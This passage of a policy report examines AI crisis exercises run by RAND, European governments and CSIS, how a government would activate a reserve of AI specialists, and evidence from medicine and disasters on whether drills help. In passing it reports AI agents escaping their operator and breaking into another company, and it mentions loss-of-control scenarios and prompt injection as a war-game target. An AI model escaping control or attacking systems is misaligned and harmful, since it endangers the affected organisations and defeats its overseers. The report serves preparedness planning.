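These results call for caution because of who played and how RAND designed the games. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the same run. In another run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, most of them junior. RAND designed the games to learn which capabilities players wished they had, and it chose an extreme scenario, so a long list of gaps was almost guaranteed. The games also could not show which gap mattered most.

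Smith and colleagues suggest giving some players in future runs the ability to analyse the attack and identify its source quickly. If those players made much better decisions than the others, that would be good evidence for paying for that capability.

RAND has used the same format for other crises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. A reserve called to that emergency would need biologists as well as AI specialists.

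### Exercises in Europe and Canada

RAND's European branch worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, to adapt the format for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise in each country. Between 15 and 20 officials played cabinet members.

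In the scenario, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT to carry out many cyberattacks. The players' government has funded and promoted the company that makes it. The players can put pressure on that company, but in the second half a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download and that has few safeguards. The government then has no developer it can press to fix the problem.

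Players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or ordinary cybercrime, and concluded that governments should agree in advance on thresholds for a crisis. The same debate would delay any reserve that officials can activate only after declaring a crisis.

The officials also couldn't reliably assess the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of its risks. They wanted independent technical experts and suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. The exercises didn't test whether those experts should be permanent staff or reservists.

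Some of the other findings follow directly from the scenario. For example, officials found it awkward to act against a company that their own government had championed, but the writers had built in that conflict. Practising it is still useful because several governments do support national AI companies. Players preferred to give the people most at risk specific advice rather than issue broad public warnings or stay silent. This is only their judgement, since the exercise had no real public to react.

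Canada held a full-day exercise on several possible AI futures in spring 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, ran it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately, but describes its findings as preliminary. This kind of exercise helps governments decide what to prepare for, but it tests less directly how an agency would respond during an incident.

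Britain helped design the three European exercises, though its own officials were not the intended participants. In October 2026 it announced a set of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). According to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), they include new incident response arrangements, which would be a natural subject for an exercise.

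### The congressional war game

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, CSIS hosted a war game about AI-enabled cyberattacks for members of two House committees. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names five members who took part, three Republicans and two Democrats.

The game is set in summer 2027. China surrounds Taiwan with a huge military exercise, and US intelligence suspects that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. The lawmakers played the US government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

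Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were ordinary transport targets, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved AI and data, including stolen credentials, misinformation and hidden instructions that trick an AI system. A side needed three more tokens than its opponent to win a target, so if the lawmakers put two tokens on ports, Red Kraken needed five to win there.

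The game had three moves:

1. The lawmakers spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running.
2. The lawmakers protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT companies that shippers and the military rely on.
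3. The lawmakers kept defending a wide range of targets. Red Kraken went after undefended AI logistics software and corrupted the data used to schedule cargo.

CSIS concludes that an attacker could delay a US deployment without doing permanent damage. That is plausible, but the rules made such a result likely, because a defender who spreads tokens across ten targets is bound to be weak somewhere. CSIS also thinks the game showed how well an agent can imitate Beijing. But CSIS trained the agent, Red Kraken, on past Chinese operations, so its moves were likely to resemble them. That resemblance doesn't show whether Red Kraken can predict what China would do next.

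CSIS recommends that agencies run more games against AI agents and that Congress renew the information-sharing law for longer. It also wants intelligence agencies to have AI experts "in-house or a phone call away", which sounds like a reserve. But its account doesn't suggest that the lawmakers had to find an expert during the game, so this recommendation is advice rather than a result of the exercise.

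According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), Representative Michael McCaul, who led the lawmakers, said afterwards that Taiwan was poorly prepared for such a fight. He was also unsure whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of agents like Red Kraken.

### What AI companies are rehearsing

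AI companies are also preparing for a disaster, but their planning has a different purpose. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios in October, Curi (2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

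OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, but said it did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes is for a company's response rather than a government's. It deals mainly with the political backlash, and much of it is about educating members of Congress before they write new laws. The companies may also practise technical responses that they don't discuss in public.

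Government planners would benefit more from knowing whether these companies expect to lend staff to the government in such a crisis. A good place to ask would be the regular tabletop exercises that CNAS proposes, which would bring together government, companies and non-profit groups.

### Which problems keep coming up

| Problem | Where players or organisers raised it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
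| Working out who is responsible, or how serious the incident is | All four runs described by Smith and colleagues; all three described by Shamir and colleagues | Fairly well supported; it also happened in July 2026 |
| Depending on companies for information | The same two sets of games; the CISA participant's blog | Best supported, because it came from different kinds of exercise and from a real incident |
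| Too few experts in government | The same two sets of games | Likely, but no game measured how many were needed |
| Slow international cooperation | The same two sets of games | Plausible, but no foreign governments were playing |
| No way to shut down only the riskiest systems | All four US runs | One scenario |
| Unreliable communications | One US run | One group's concern |
| Corrupted logistics data | The congressional war game | One game, with rules that favoured a concentrated attack |

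The two sets of RAND games produced many of the same findings, but they are not independent, because both put players in a cabinet-level meeting, used a large cyberattack and made the situation worse halfway through. The July 2026 incident is a better check. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's help to tell whose agent had broken in, which supports what the players said about finding the source and getting information from companies. The incident provides less evidence about shutdowns, because OpenAI could stop its own agents.

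The main findings do not include confusion over who is in charge, although former officials have warned that this is a common problem for civilian reserves. The games were poorly suited to finding it because everyone at the table was a cabinet member and somebody had already called the meeting, so nobody had to work out which agency should lead. An exercise for duty officers would be much more likely to expose it.

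Not all of these weaknesses are specific to AI. Harding and Dickson's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* describes CSIS games about destructive cyberattacks in which policymakers had no coherent way of thinking about cyber conflict. A government could fix some of these problems through better cyber planning and keep its scarce AI specialists for the rest.

### Where were the surge staff?

CISA's first exercise came closest to involving surge staff, because it included AI experts from companies, the kind of people a reserve would recruit. But they represented their employers. None of the published accounts describes them joining a government team, taking orders from an official or stepping aside because of a conflict of interest.

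Participants in the RAND games, including former officials and outside analysts, played government leaders. They could say they wanted specialists without finding out how long it would take to get them. In the congressional game, lawmakers divided up tokens rather than people.

The exercises therefore provide evidence of demand for AI expertise, but not of whether a government could supply it. When players asked for a rapid analysis of the rogue agents, the facilitator could have asked which experts they wanted, who employed those experts and who had the authority to call them in. This small change would have made the exercises more useful by showing, within two hours, whether any of the players knew the answers.

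### What the public cannot see

Published findings cover only some of the exercises that have taken place. Girven counted 52 runs of RAND's games, across nine scenarios, in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The reports on Robot Insurgency and the escaped virus together cover 14 runs. RAND has written up other scenarios too, including one in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), but readers can't tell whether the published runs are typical.

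Public information about government exercises is even less complete. The World Internet Conference's results do not name the countries that had joined multinational AI exercises. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) promised a webcast of only the opening statements of the congressional game, and reporters had to leave before play began. The public therefore knows broadly how the lawmakers defended each target, but not what they argued about or what information they asked for.

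Some of this secrecy is justified, because officials are more willing to admit ignorance in private and a detailed list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But it also prevents agencies from learning from each other's mistakes and outsiders from checking whether the organisers fixed anything. The clearest public result of any of these exercises is still CISA's playbook. Organisers could keep the discussion private and still publish how long the main decisions took, whether players asked for outside experts, and which corrections had been finished a year later.

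## How is a call-up rehearsed?

A government that activates a reserve has to complete nine steps:

1. Somebody reports an event that could justify a call-up.
2. An official with the authority declares an activation.
3. The reserve's office contacts its members.
4. Employers release them.
5. Ethics staff check for conflicts of interest.
6. The agency issues access and equipment.
7. A supervisor assigns tasks.
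8. One shift hands over to the next.
9. The agency releases people and debriefs them.

No published account of an AI exercise describes these steps, so the evidence on where they fail comes from hospitals, cyber incidents and national emergency plans.

### Getting the report to the right person

A call-up can stall before any official hears of the incident. In May 2026 the security firm GitGuardian asked for help telling CISA that a contractor had published dozens of the agency's internal credentials on a public code-sharing site. The files had been there for almost six months, and CISA learned of them from a security news site, KrebsOnSecurity (2026). According to ASIS International, the response was delayed because CISA had not set up its reporting channel to take reports about its own weaknesses. HSToday's *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident* describes how the agency also had no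 plan for this kind of leak and had to write one during the first stage of the incident.

A rehearsal can begin with a test report sent to the agency's public address on a Saturday night. Observers would record when somebody reads it and when it reaches an official who can request an activation. The sender should be somebody the agency doesn't expect, such as a company that knows an AI agent has attacked it but doesn't know whose agent it was.

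### Who can declare an emergency in the United States?

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-41* (2016) sets out the US rules for cyber incidents. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* explains that directives like this stay in force after the president who signed them leaves office, unless a later one replaces them.

The directive creates a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for each significant cyber incident to bring the responding agencies together. The National Security Council's senior committees can order one, and so can the Cyber Response Group, a committee of senior officials from the relevant agencies. Any two agencies that normally attend the Cyber Response Group can request one. The government must form one if an incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the whole country.

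The FBI then leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security leads technical help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. No single agency is in charge, and each normally keeps control of its own staff. A reservist in a meeting with all three might not know which can give her orders, so her activation notice should name her supervisor.

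PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a network that endangers computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so it would probably cover an AI system that malfunctions and shuts down part of a power grid. But it fits poorly when a model teaches somebody to make a pathogen, because every computer involved is working normally. A hospital model that recommends the wrong doses is harder to classify, and lawyers could spend hours debating whether it has damaged the "integrity" of information.

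It is unclear who would lead the response to an AI incident outside that definition. The AI task force under the director of national intelligence has 120 days to analyse and report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its job is policy rather than emergency response. The task force does not include CISA, the agency with the most experience helping victims of cyberattacks (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). At least one US rehearsal should use an incident with no break-in, to see whether no agency, one agency or several claim the lead.

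### How the United Kingdom convenes a crisis response

The UK system is easier to apply to AI because it covers every kind of crisis, deliberate or not. According to the UK government's *Amber Book* (2025), local services handle most emergencies, a lead government department coordinates larger ones, and the most serious go to COBR, a system of ministerial meetings and support staff that the Cabinet Office runs.

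The Cabinet Office may hear of an incident from a department, a local responder or its own round-the-clock watch team. It assesses how serious the incident is and whether the lead department can cope. The Prime Minister's Office then decides whether to activate COBR, on the advice of the Cabinet Office and the lead department.

An AI failure could meet a threshold for COBR even without a cyberattack. One of the guiding thresholds is a rare or unique event that differs substantially from what planners assumed, and a serious loss-of-control incident would fit that description well. If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response until that is decided.

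Official documents don't quite agree on who makes the decision, though. The Food Standards Agency's *Incident Management Plan*, updated in April 2026, gives it to the Cabinet Office, in consultation with the Prime Minister's Office and the lead department. The difference may only be loose wording, but a rehearsal would be a good opportunity to check.

COBR mostly uses outside scientists as advisers, and its main source of independent scientific advice is the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. The group could ask AI researchers what a model might do next, but it is not a team for searching a company's servers. Convening COBR also doesn't oblige an AI company to cooperate. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, wants a law that would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models in a crisis, according to Burges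 Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

In February 2026 an MP asked how the government coordinates preparations across departments for a loss of control of AI. The minister replied that many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to research at the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### When is an AI incident serious enough?

The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* includes a common scale that US cyber agencies use to rate the severity of an incident. AI has no agreed equivalent, and RAND found no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency over loss of control.

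Managers can disagree about even a simple threshold for calling in extra staff. *When disaster strikes*, a survey of emergency clinics in Norway, asked head doctors how many patients they would have to expect before doing so. About 45 per cent would do it for five patients, 75 per cent for ten and 83 per cent for fifteen. Only 37 per cent thought their staff were well trained in calling staff in. A count is less informative in an AI incident, because an official who hears that one AI agent has escaped can't tell from that number whether the agent is harmless or is copying itself onto hundreds of servers.

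An agency may also need an AI specialist to judge whether an incident requires a call-up. CISA's (2024) draft update to the national cyber response plan puts the decision about whether an incident is significant in a detection phase, before the main response. If a reserve can be activated only after that decision, its members will arrive too late to help make it.

Agreeing on levels in advance would reduce the problem. Britain's emergency press officers already have three levels, which set the team's size and who approves its messages, according to the Government Communication Service's *Crisis communications operating model*. An AI reserve could use levels like the following, which are invented and which no government has adopted.

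| Level | Trigger | Who approves | Call-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After four hours, an agency can't tell whether an AI system is behind an incident, or whose it is | Duty manager | One or two members, working remotely if possible |
| 2 | An AI system is outside its operator's control, and the operator hasn't stopped it within 12 hours | Head of the agency | Up to 20 members |
| 3 | An AI incident threatens lives or several critical services | President's or prime minister's office | Everyone with a relevant skill |

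The first two triggers depend on time, so officials don't have to agree on how dangerous a model is before asking for help. Under this scheme, a duty manager could have sent someone to help Hugging Face in July 2026 without waiting for the White House.

AI can also worsen an emergency that has already begun. In *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, Horton (2026) reports that a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute has urged the UK to write a separate AI crisis strategy, because people use AI to spread disinformation after events such as terror attacks. COBR might already be meeting when this disinformation spreads, so officials would need a trigger for calling in specialists that is separate from the one for declaring a crisis.

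The Amber Book advises officials who are in doubt to activate COBR and stand it down later if necessary. That is sensible for civil servants, but each false alarm in a reserve makes members' employers less patient. A less disruptive first step would be a standby message asking members whether they could start within 24 hours, without yet calling anyone up.

### Reaching members and getting them released

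Before the 2024 Olympics, an anaesthesia and intensive care department at a hospital in the Paris region tested how many of its doctors would answer an emergency alert. In daytime tests more than 80 per cent did, and reinforcements could assemble within 30 minutes. At night 3 per cent did, or about one doctor in a department of 44, because the doctors had silenced their phones. Lamamri, David and colleagues (2025), in *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games*, report that the hospital's alert system couldn't override silent mode. One proposed remedy was for the crisis unit to keep trying to reach each person.

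Using several ways to contact staff also helps if one fails. When a hospital in El Paso, Texas, called in staff after a mass shooting in 2019, 14 of the 16 departments surveyed used phone calls and 12 used text messages. Thirteen used at least two methods, according to the *Report on the El Paso Mass Casualty Incident Hospital Response*. In all, 132 extra people came in from those departments.

These are hospital employees who expect emergencies and mostly live nearby. AI reservists would be spread around the country, and some might be abroad, so the Paris daytime figure is an optimistic guide to their response. Cyber reserves would be a better comparison, but they rarely publish how many members answer a call.

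At three minutes a call, one person would need 15 hours to ring 300 members. An automatic message could reach everybody at once, with staff then ringing those who haven't replied. An attacker could imitate an official's voice and send the reserve to the wrong place, so members also need a way to check that a call-up is real, such as ringing back on a number they already have.

In a drill, the reserve's office should also ring a researcher's employer and ask whether it would release that person today. The company may have agreed to do so, but the manager who made the agreement may have left, or the duty manager may never have heard of it. A conflict-of-interest check can also fail if the only ethics officer is asleep.

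### Access, tasks and handovers

In August 2024 a large US federal agency asked CISA to investigate a break-in. The agency couldn't give CISA remote access to its main log system, so at first the responders couldn't review all the logs. They also had to wait for the agency's change control board to approve their monitoring tools before they could install them. The agency hadn't tested its response plan for a long time, and the plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. CISA concluded in a 2025 advisory that a tabletop exercise could have exposed these problems.

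CISA's responders were full-time federal staff who do this work regularly. A university researcher on her first call-up would probably face longer delays. An agency could avoid some of these by creating dormant accounts for reservists, preparing laptops and giving one official the power to approve urgent changes out of hours. Equipment checklists also help. After the Paris hospital introduced one for each resuscitation site, its staff could equip eight sites within 15 minutes of an alert.

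Specialists who have arrived and logged in can still get in one another's way. The Paris hospital assigned two senior doctors to direct patients and staff, and barred them from treating anyone. An AI response should likewise have someone who assigns work and does not analyse logs. The Paris staff also found it harder to keep track of patients' identities than to treat the patients. The equivalent difficulty for AI responders would be keeping track of who holds which copy of which log.

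Uninvited help can make this worse. In El Paso, half the departments surveyed had staff turn up without a specific call. Well-meaning AI researchers might similarly start contacting a company or examining leaked files on their own. A reserve needs one place where everybody checks in before touching evidence.

A response that runs day and night also needs shifts from the start. The Cabinet Office draws up rotas when it activates COBR. At each handover, the outgoing specialist should explain in writing and in person what she has established, what she only suspects and what the next person must not change. Otherwise the next shift may repeat her work, or restart a server she had deliberately left alone.

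Governments should decide early when surge staff can go home. British guidance is that COBR should typically run for no longer than three to four weeks, and that the official in charge should set out in the early stages the conditions for ending it. Reservists are keen to return to work, so it is easy to neglect the last step, when the agency has to close their accounts, collect their equipment and remind them what they may not discuss. The agency should also debrief them during their last paid shift, because it may be hard to bring them back together afterwards.

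### Four drills

An agency can test most of these steps separately, without waiting for a full-scale exercise.

| Drill | What people do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Contact test | Members reply to a message, sometimes at night or on a holiday | How many reply within an hour, four hours and a day |
| No-notice recall | A small group leaves work and reports for duty, with employers' agreement in advance to take part | How many employers release people, and when each person arrives |
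| Log-in test | Members log in on agency equipment and open a practice file | How many succeed without help, and what stops the rest |
| Timed first shift | Two members go from the call to a finished task, then hand over to two others | Time from the call to the first useful finding; what the second pair misunderstands |

The organisers should give employers a window of several weeks for the year's no-notice recalls, but not the dates. If members know the date of a recall, they will charge their phones and clear their diaries, and the test won't measure how well they respond without notice.

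The timed first shift is the most realistic drill. An agency could plant problems in it, such as an expired account or a member whose employer turns out to own the model. It could also hide a false statement in the first pair's notes to see whether the second pair checks the evidence. Small reserves should be careful with percentages, because if only 12 members have a rare skill, one person on holiday changes the answer rate by about eight percentage points.

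### How many of 300 members would actually be available?

The results of these drills let a government estimate how many people it could use. The rates below are invented.

| Step | Rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | | 300 |
| Answer within a day | 80% | 240 |
| Employer releases them | 60% | 144 |
| No conflict of interest | 70% | about 101 |
| Right skill for this incident | 50% | about 50 |

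Together, the four rates leave about 50 of the 300 people (300 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 50.4). About five out of six are lost, although none of the rates looks disastrous on its own.

Fifty people would also have to work in shifts during a round-the-clock response. If each worked 40 hours a week, about twelve would be on duty at any moment, fewer than the twenty that the agency in the power-grid example wanted.

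Because the rates multiply, raising any of them by a fifth gives the same result, about ten more people. The cost is very different:

| Change | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Answer rate from 80% to 96% | Current phone numbers, a second way to reach each member and regular tests |
| Release rate from 60% to 72% | Agreements with employers, and perhaps money to cover absent staff |
| Conflict-free rate from 70% to 84% | More members without shares in AI companies |
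| Skill rate from 50% to 60% | Replacing 30 members with people who have the missing skill |
| List from 300 to 360 members | Recruiting and vetting 60 people, at more than $5,000 each for a first Top Secret clearance |

Raising the answer rate would cost the least because it mostly takes administrative work. The larger list would cost at least $300,000 in clearances alone if every new member needed one. But even if all 300 members answered, only about 63 would be available, and the agency would then have to persuade employers to release more of them.

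The office can also check skills before it calls anyone. It would then contact 150 people instead of 300, disturb half as many employers, and still end up with about 50 people.

The answer rate matters most in the first hours. If only 3 per cent of members answered a night-time call, as in Paris, that would be nine people, of whom about two would be available by morning.

The estimate of 50 could also be far too high, because the same cause can remove people at several steps. Multiplying the rates assumes that members with the right skill are as likely as anyone else to be released and free of conflicts. Suppose instead that many of them work for the company whose model has failed. Of the 240 people who answer, 120 have the right skill. Employers release only 40 per cent of them, or 48 people, and half of those have a conflict, which leaves 24 specialists. If employers release 80 per cent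 of the other 120, and 80 per cent of those released have no conflict, the overall release and no-conflict rates are still 60 and 70 per cent, so multiplying them still gives an estimate of 50.

Other events that could keep many members away at once include a public holiday, a failed phone network and a flaw shared by several developers' models. An obvious emergency can instead bring people in, as in El Paso, where staff came in unasked, so some members who ignore a drill would probably answer a real call. A reserve should still plan on the lower turnout it gets in drills. It should also record the results by skill and employer to see which people tend to be missing together.

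## Do exercises and training improve the response to real emergencies?

Exercises usually make people feel more prepared and often teach them something, but few studies have checked whether participants then respond better to a real emergency. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, disaster response and cybersecurity teaching. No published study has measured how an exercise affected the response to an AI incident.

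### Four kinds of improvement

Suppose a university researcher joins an AI reserve and takes part in an exercise on handling evidence. Afterwards she might feel more prepared, know that restarting a server can destroy evidence, or copy a log faster in the next exercise. But the government is paying for her to copy the log correctly in a real incident.

Researchers often sort training outcomes with the Kirkpatrick model, which separates participants' reactions, their learning, their behaviour at work, and the results for their organisation or its patients. Prashanth and colleagues added a category for performance during an exercise. For example, a paramedic who sorts simulated casualties correctly has shown more than knowledge of the rules, but hasn't yet applied them at a real crash.

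There is less evidence that training improves performance than that participants respond well to it, and less still about its effects after the training ends. *Tabletop Simulations in Medical Emergencies* (2025) reviewed 70 studies, of which 65 reported positive results. This high rate probably reflects easy tests more than effective exercises, since over half the studies looked only at participants' reactions. Just two of the 70 were randomised trials. *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness* (Saouli, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed disaster training that uses virtual reality and similar tools. Of the 25 completed studies it covered, 14 measured performance during the training, but almost none measured effects beyond it.

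| Review | Completed studies | Measured behaviour at work | Measured results for an organisation or patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tabletop Simulations in Medical Emergencies* | 70 | 7 | 1 |
| Prashanth and colleagues | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Saouli and colleagues | 25 | 1 | 0 |

Even these small numbers overstate the evidence. One of the two behaviour studies that Prashanth and colleagues found counted participants who later became preparedness coordinators or trainee instructors, which shows that they stayed interested but not that they responded better. Another study tracked how prepared hospitals were over two years, but no real emergency tested them. Saouli and colleagues counted behaviour in a simulation as behaviour at work. Only one of the 13 studies that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed, a study from Manchester, covered the response to a real disaster.

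The quality of the research is also a problem. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies with lessons on how to run public health exercises. Ten described a single exercise, and many relied on participant surveys and the designers' opinions. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Skryabina and colleagues' 2017 review of 86 studies found that only a few reported any long-term effect on people's work or on a real response.

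Large emergencies are rare, so researchers have few chances to compare trained and untrained responders. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* makes this point about US health security. The country had spent well over $20 billion on it since 2002 but had little systematic data on which programmes worked best.

Researchers can measure how training affects the response to real emergencies when those emergencies are common, as they are in children's intensive care. *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes* found 16 studies of simulation training in this setting that measured results with real patients, such as how quickly teams responded, whether they followed resuscitation rules and how many patients died. The studies were too different to combine into one estimate. An AI reserve could collect similar data if it sent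 one or two people to many small incidents, but a reserve that waits for a catastrophe will have almost nothing to measure.

### Feeling readier and knowing more

Participants often report high confidence after exercises. After a pandemic tabletop exercise in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. Some of that agreement may be politeness or relief, since participants had just spent time on the exercise, often with colleagues.

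Training can produce learning too. *Training Nurses for Disasters* describes a randomised trial of 100 nurses in Taiwan, in which readiness was still higher 12 weeks after a two-day course. In another study, of 150 nursing students in Turkey, the share who felt confident rose from 23 to 88 per cent. The Taiwanese trial is better evidence because it had a comparison group and its effect lasted for months. Neither study shows how participants would cope with a real disaster, and earlier research on training found that skills fade without practice.

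Participants can like an exercise and still doubt that it found the most important problems. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps. Countries that had exercised together said that this improved their response to the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, but that is their own assessment.

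### What predicts success during an exercise

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) compares teams that complete their tasks in a tabletop exercise with teams that don't. It covers 23 teams, 76 people in total, in five exercises held in late 2024. Computing students in the Czech Republic did four of the exercises during a course on incident response. The fifth took place at an event in Estonia, with teams from universities and vocational schools and one team of educators. Each exercise lasted about 90 minutes and had up to 18 tasks, such as investigating suspicious connections or advising people affected by an attack.

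The exercise software recorded every action and email. Three people rated the emails using Bloom's taxonomy, a scale that runs from remembering a fact to creating something new. "Thanks for the info" is at the bottom, and a request to draft a public statement is at the top. For each task, the researchers compared the highest level in the team's emails with the level the task required. A match scored 0, a gap of one level scored 1, and a larger gap scored 2.

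Each extra point in a team's gap was associated with about 35 per cent lower odds of completing the task. Once the researchers allowed for the gap, the level of the emails didn't predict success. A team deciding whether to tell the national cyber agency about an attack is therefore more likely to fail if its emails only acknowledge messages, but sophisticated emails don't help when the task is just to send some logs.

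However, the gap explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in success. In a fifth of cases there were no emails, mostly because the task was simple, such as blocking an internet address. The researchers gave these cases the worst score for the gap, so a team could do a simple job correctly without writing to anyone and still count as badly mismatched.

A statistical model that used the emails' wording and the activity logs did much better than one that used only the Bloom ratings. Given one completed task and one failed task, it would rate the completed one as more likely to succeed about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the Bloom model and 50 per cent for guessing. A facilitator could use such a model to spot a team that needs help, although it would be hard to tell from the model what the team was doing wrong.

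Borchers and colleagues do not show that participants learned from the exercises. Their results are correlations, they had no separate test of learning, and they left out what team members said aloud. The Czech students did four exercises over several weeks, but the published analysis doesn't compare one exercise with the next to see whether they improved. The most useful idea for an AI exercise is to check whether players' messages fit the decision they face. If an inject requires somebody to approve a shutdown and the players reply only that they have noted it, observers should record a problem even if the discussion sounds busy.

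### Did rehearsal help in Manchester?

In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises a week apart, both using a new plan for sharing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. Exercise Socrates simulated, in real time, a suicide bombing and gun attack at the airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

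Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders. Some interviewees described specific changes that came from the exercises. Ambulance controllers didn't have to call around to find out who could take patients, because each hospital already knew how many to expect. One interviewee had learned from an exercise called Socrates to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and another said that the exercise had led to a better system for blood transfusions. These accounts are more convincing than a general statement that the exercise was useful, because they link something people practised to something they did on the night.

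The survey results are weaker. The 36 people who had taken part in an exercise felt better trained than the 50 who hadn't, but the two groups rated their own performance, the clarity of their roles and how well their organisation was run almost the same. The exercises may have made little difference to these things, or untrained staff may have done well because they were working alongside colleagues who had rehearsed, as some interviewees said. In the second case, comparing the two groups would hide a real benefit. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

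Socrates seems to have helped more than Elsa, the tabletop exercise. Of its participants, 86 per cent said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38 per cent for Elsa. Only 13 people answered about Elsa, and eight of them had attended both, so this is only weak evidence that practising tasks works better than discussing them.

Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. The study relies on what volunteers remembered up to seven months later, with no comparison to a city that hadn't rehearsed. Several of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which had helped to test the casualty plan. The study covers only the health services. A public inquiry later found serious failures elsewhere in the response, including by the fire service, whose crews took more than two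 hours to reach the arena.

It is still reasonable to believe the exercises helped the hospitals, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The real attack closely resembled the rehearsed one and came only two months later, in the same city and with the same plan. One interviewee, who had panicked for a couple of minutes before falling into "training mode", wasn't sure the training would have taken over if the exercise had been six months earlier. AI reservists may wait much longer than that for an incident, and the incident may look nothing like their last exercise.

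### Exercises that foresaw a disaster

In July 2004, Louisiana officials spent five days on an exercise about Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and trapped residents who had no way to leave. Hurricane Katrina did much the same 13 months later. The exercise had identified one of the disaster's worst problems, but a Senate investigation found that the planning that began with Pam was still unfinished when Katrina struck. The unfinished work included arrangements to move people without cars, for whom officials had not found buses.

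In 2016, Britain rehearsed for a flu pandemic in a three-day exercise called Exercise Cygnus. Its final report found that the country's preparations were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". According to *Lloyd*, an article by Peters in the local government magazine The MJ, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that central government had kept the lessons secret from local government. Councils are responsible for social care and much of public health, so withholding the lessons made it hard for them to correct the weaknesses the exercise had found.

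The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) has a section on past exercises headed "A lack of action". According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations in England, the inquiry found that the UK had failed to learn fully from exercises and earlier outbreaks. The inquiry also criticised the lack of attention to systems for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating them. The Cygnus exercise would not have corrected that by itself, because its scenario began several weeks into a flu pandemic, when containing the first cases was no longer the main task.

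In 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a new flu virus that spread from China. The draft report that October described shortages of protective equipment and confusion over which agency was in charge. Both problems returned with COVID-19 a few months later. Officials had only about three months between the draft report and the first confirmed US case, but Crimson Contagion was far from the first warning. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), federal agencies held 74 joint exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, but didn't routinely work together to look for recurring problems.

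GAO compared reports from some of those exercises with real incidents and the response to COVID-19, and found long-standing weaknesses, which its 2023 *Biodefense* update listed as coordination, the handling of information, and the planning and running of the exercises themselves. Around the same time, GAO's Chris Currie told Federal News Network that nobody had done a truly comprehensive review of the COVID-19 response. If agencies don't study the real emergency either, they can't tell which of their exercises were worth holding.

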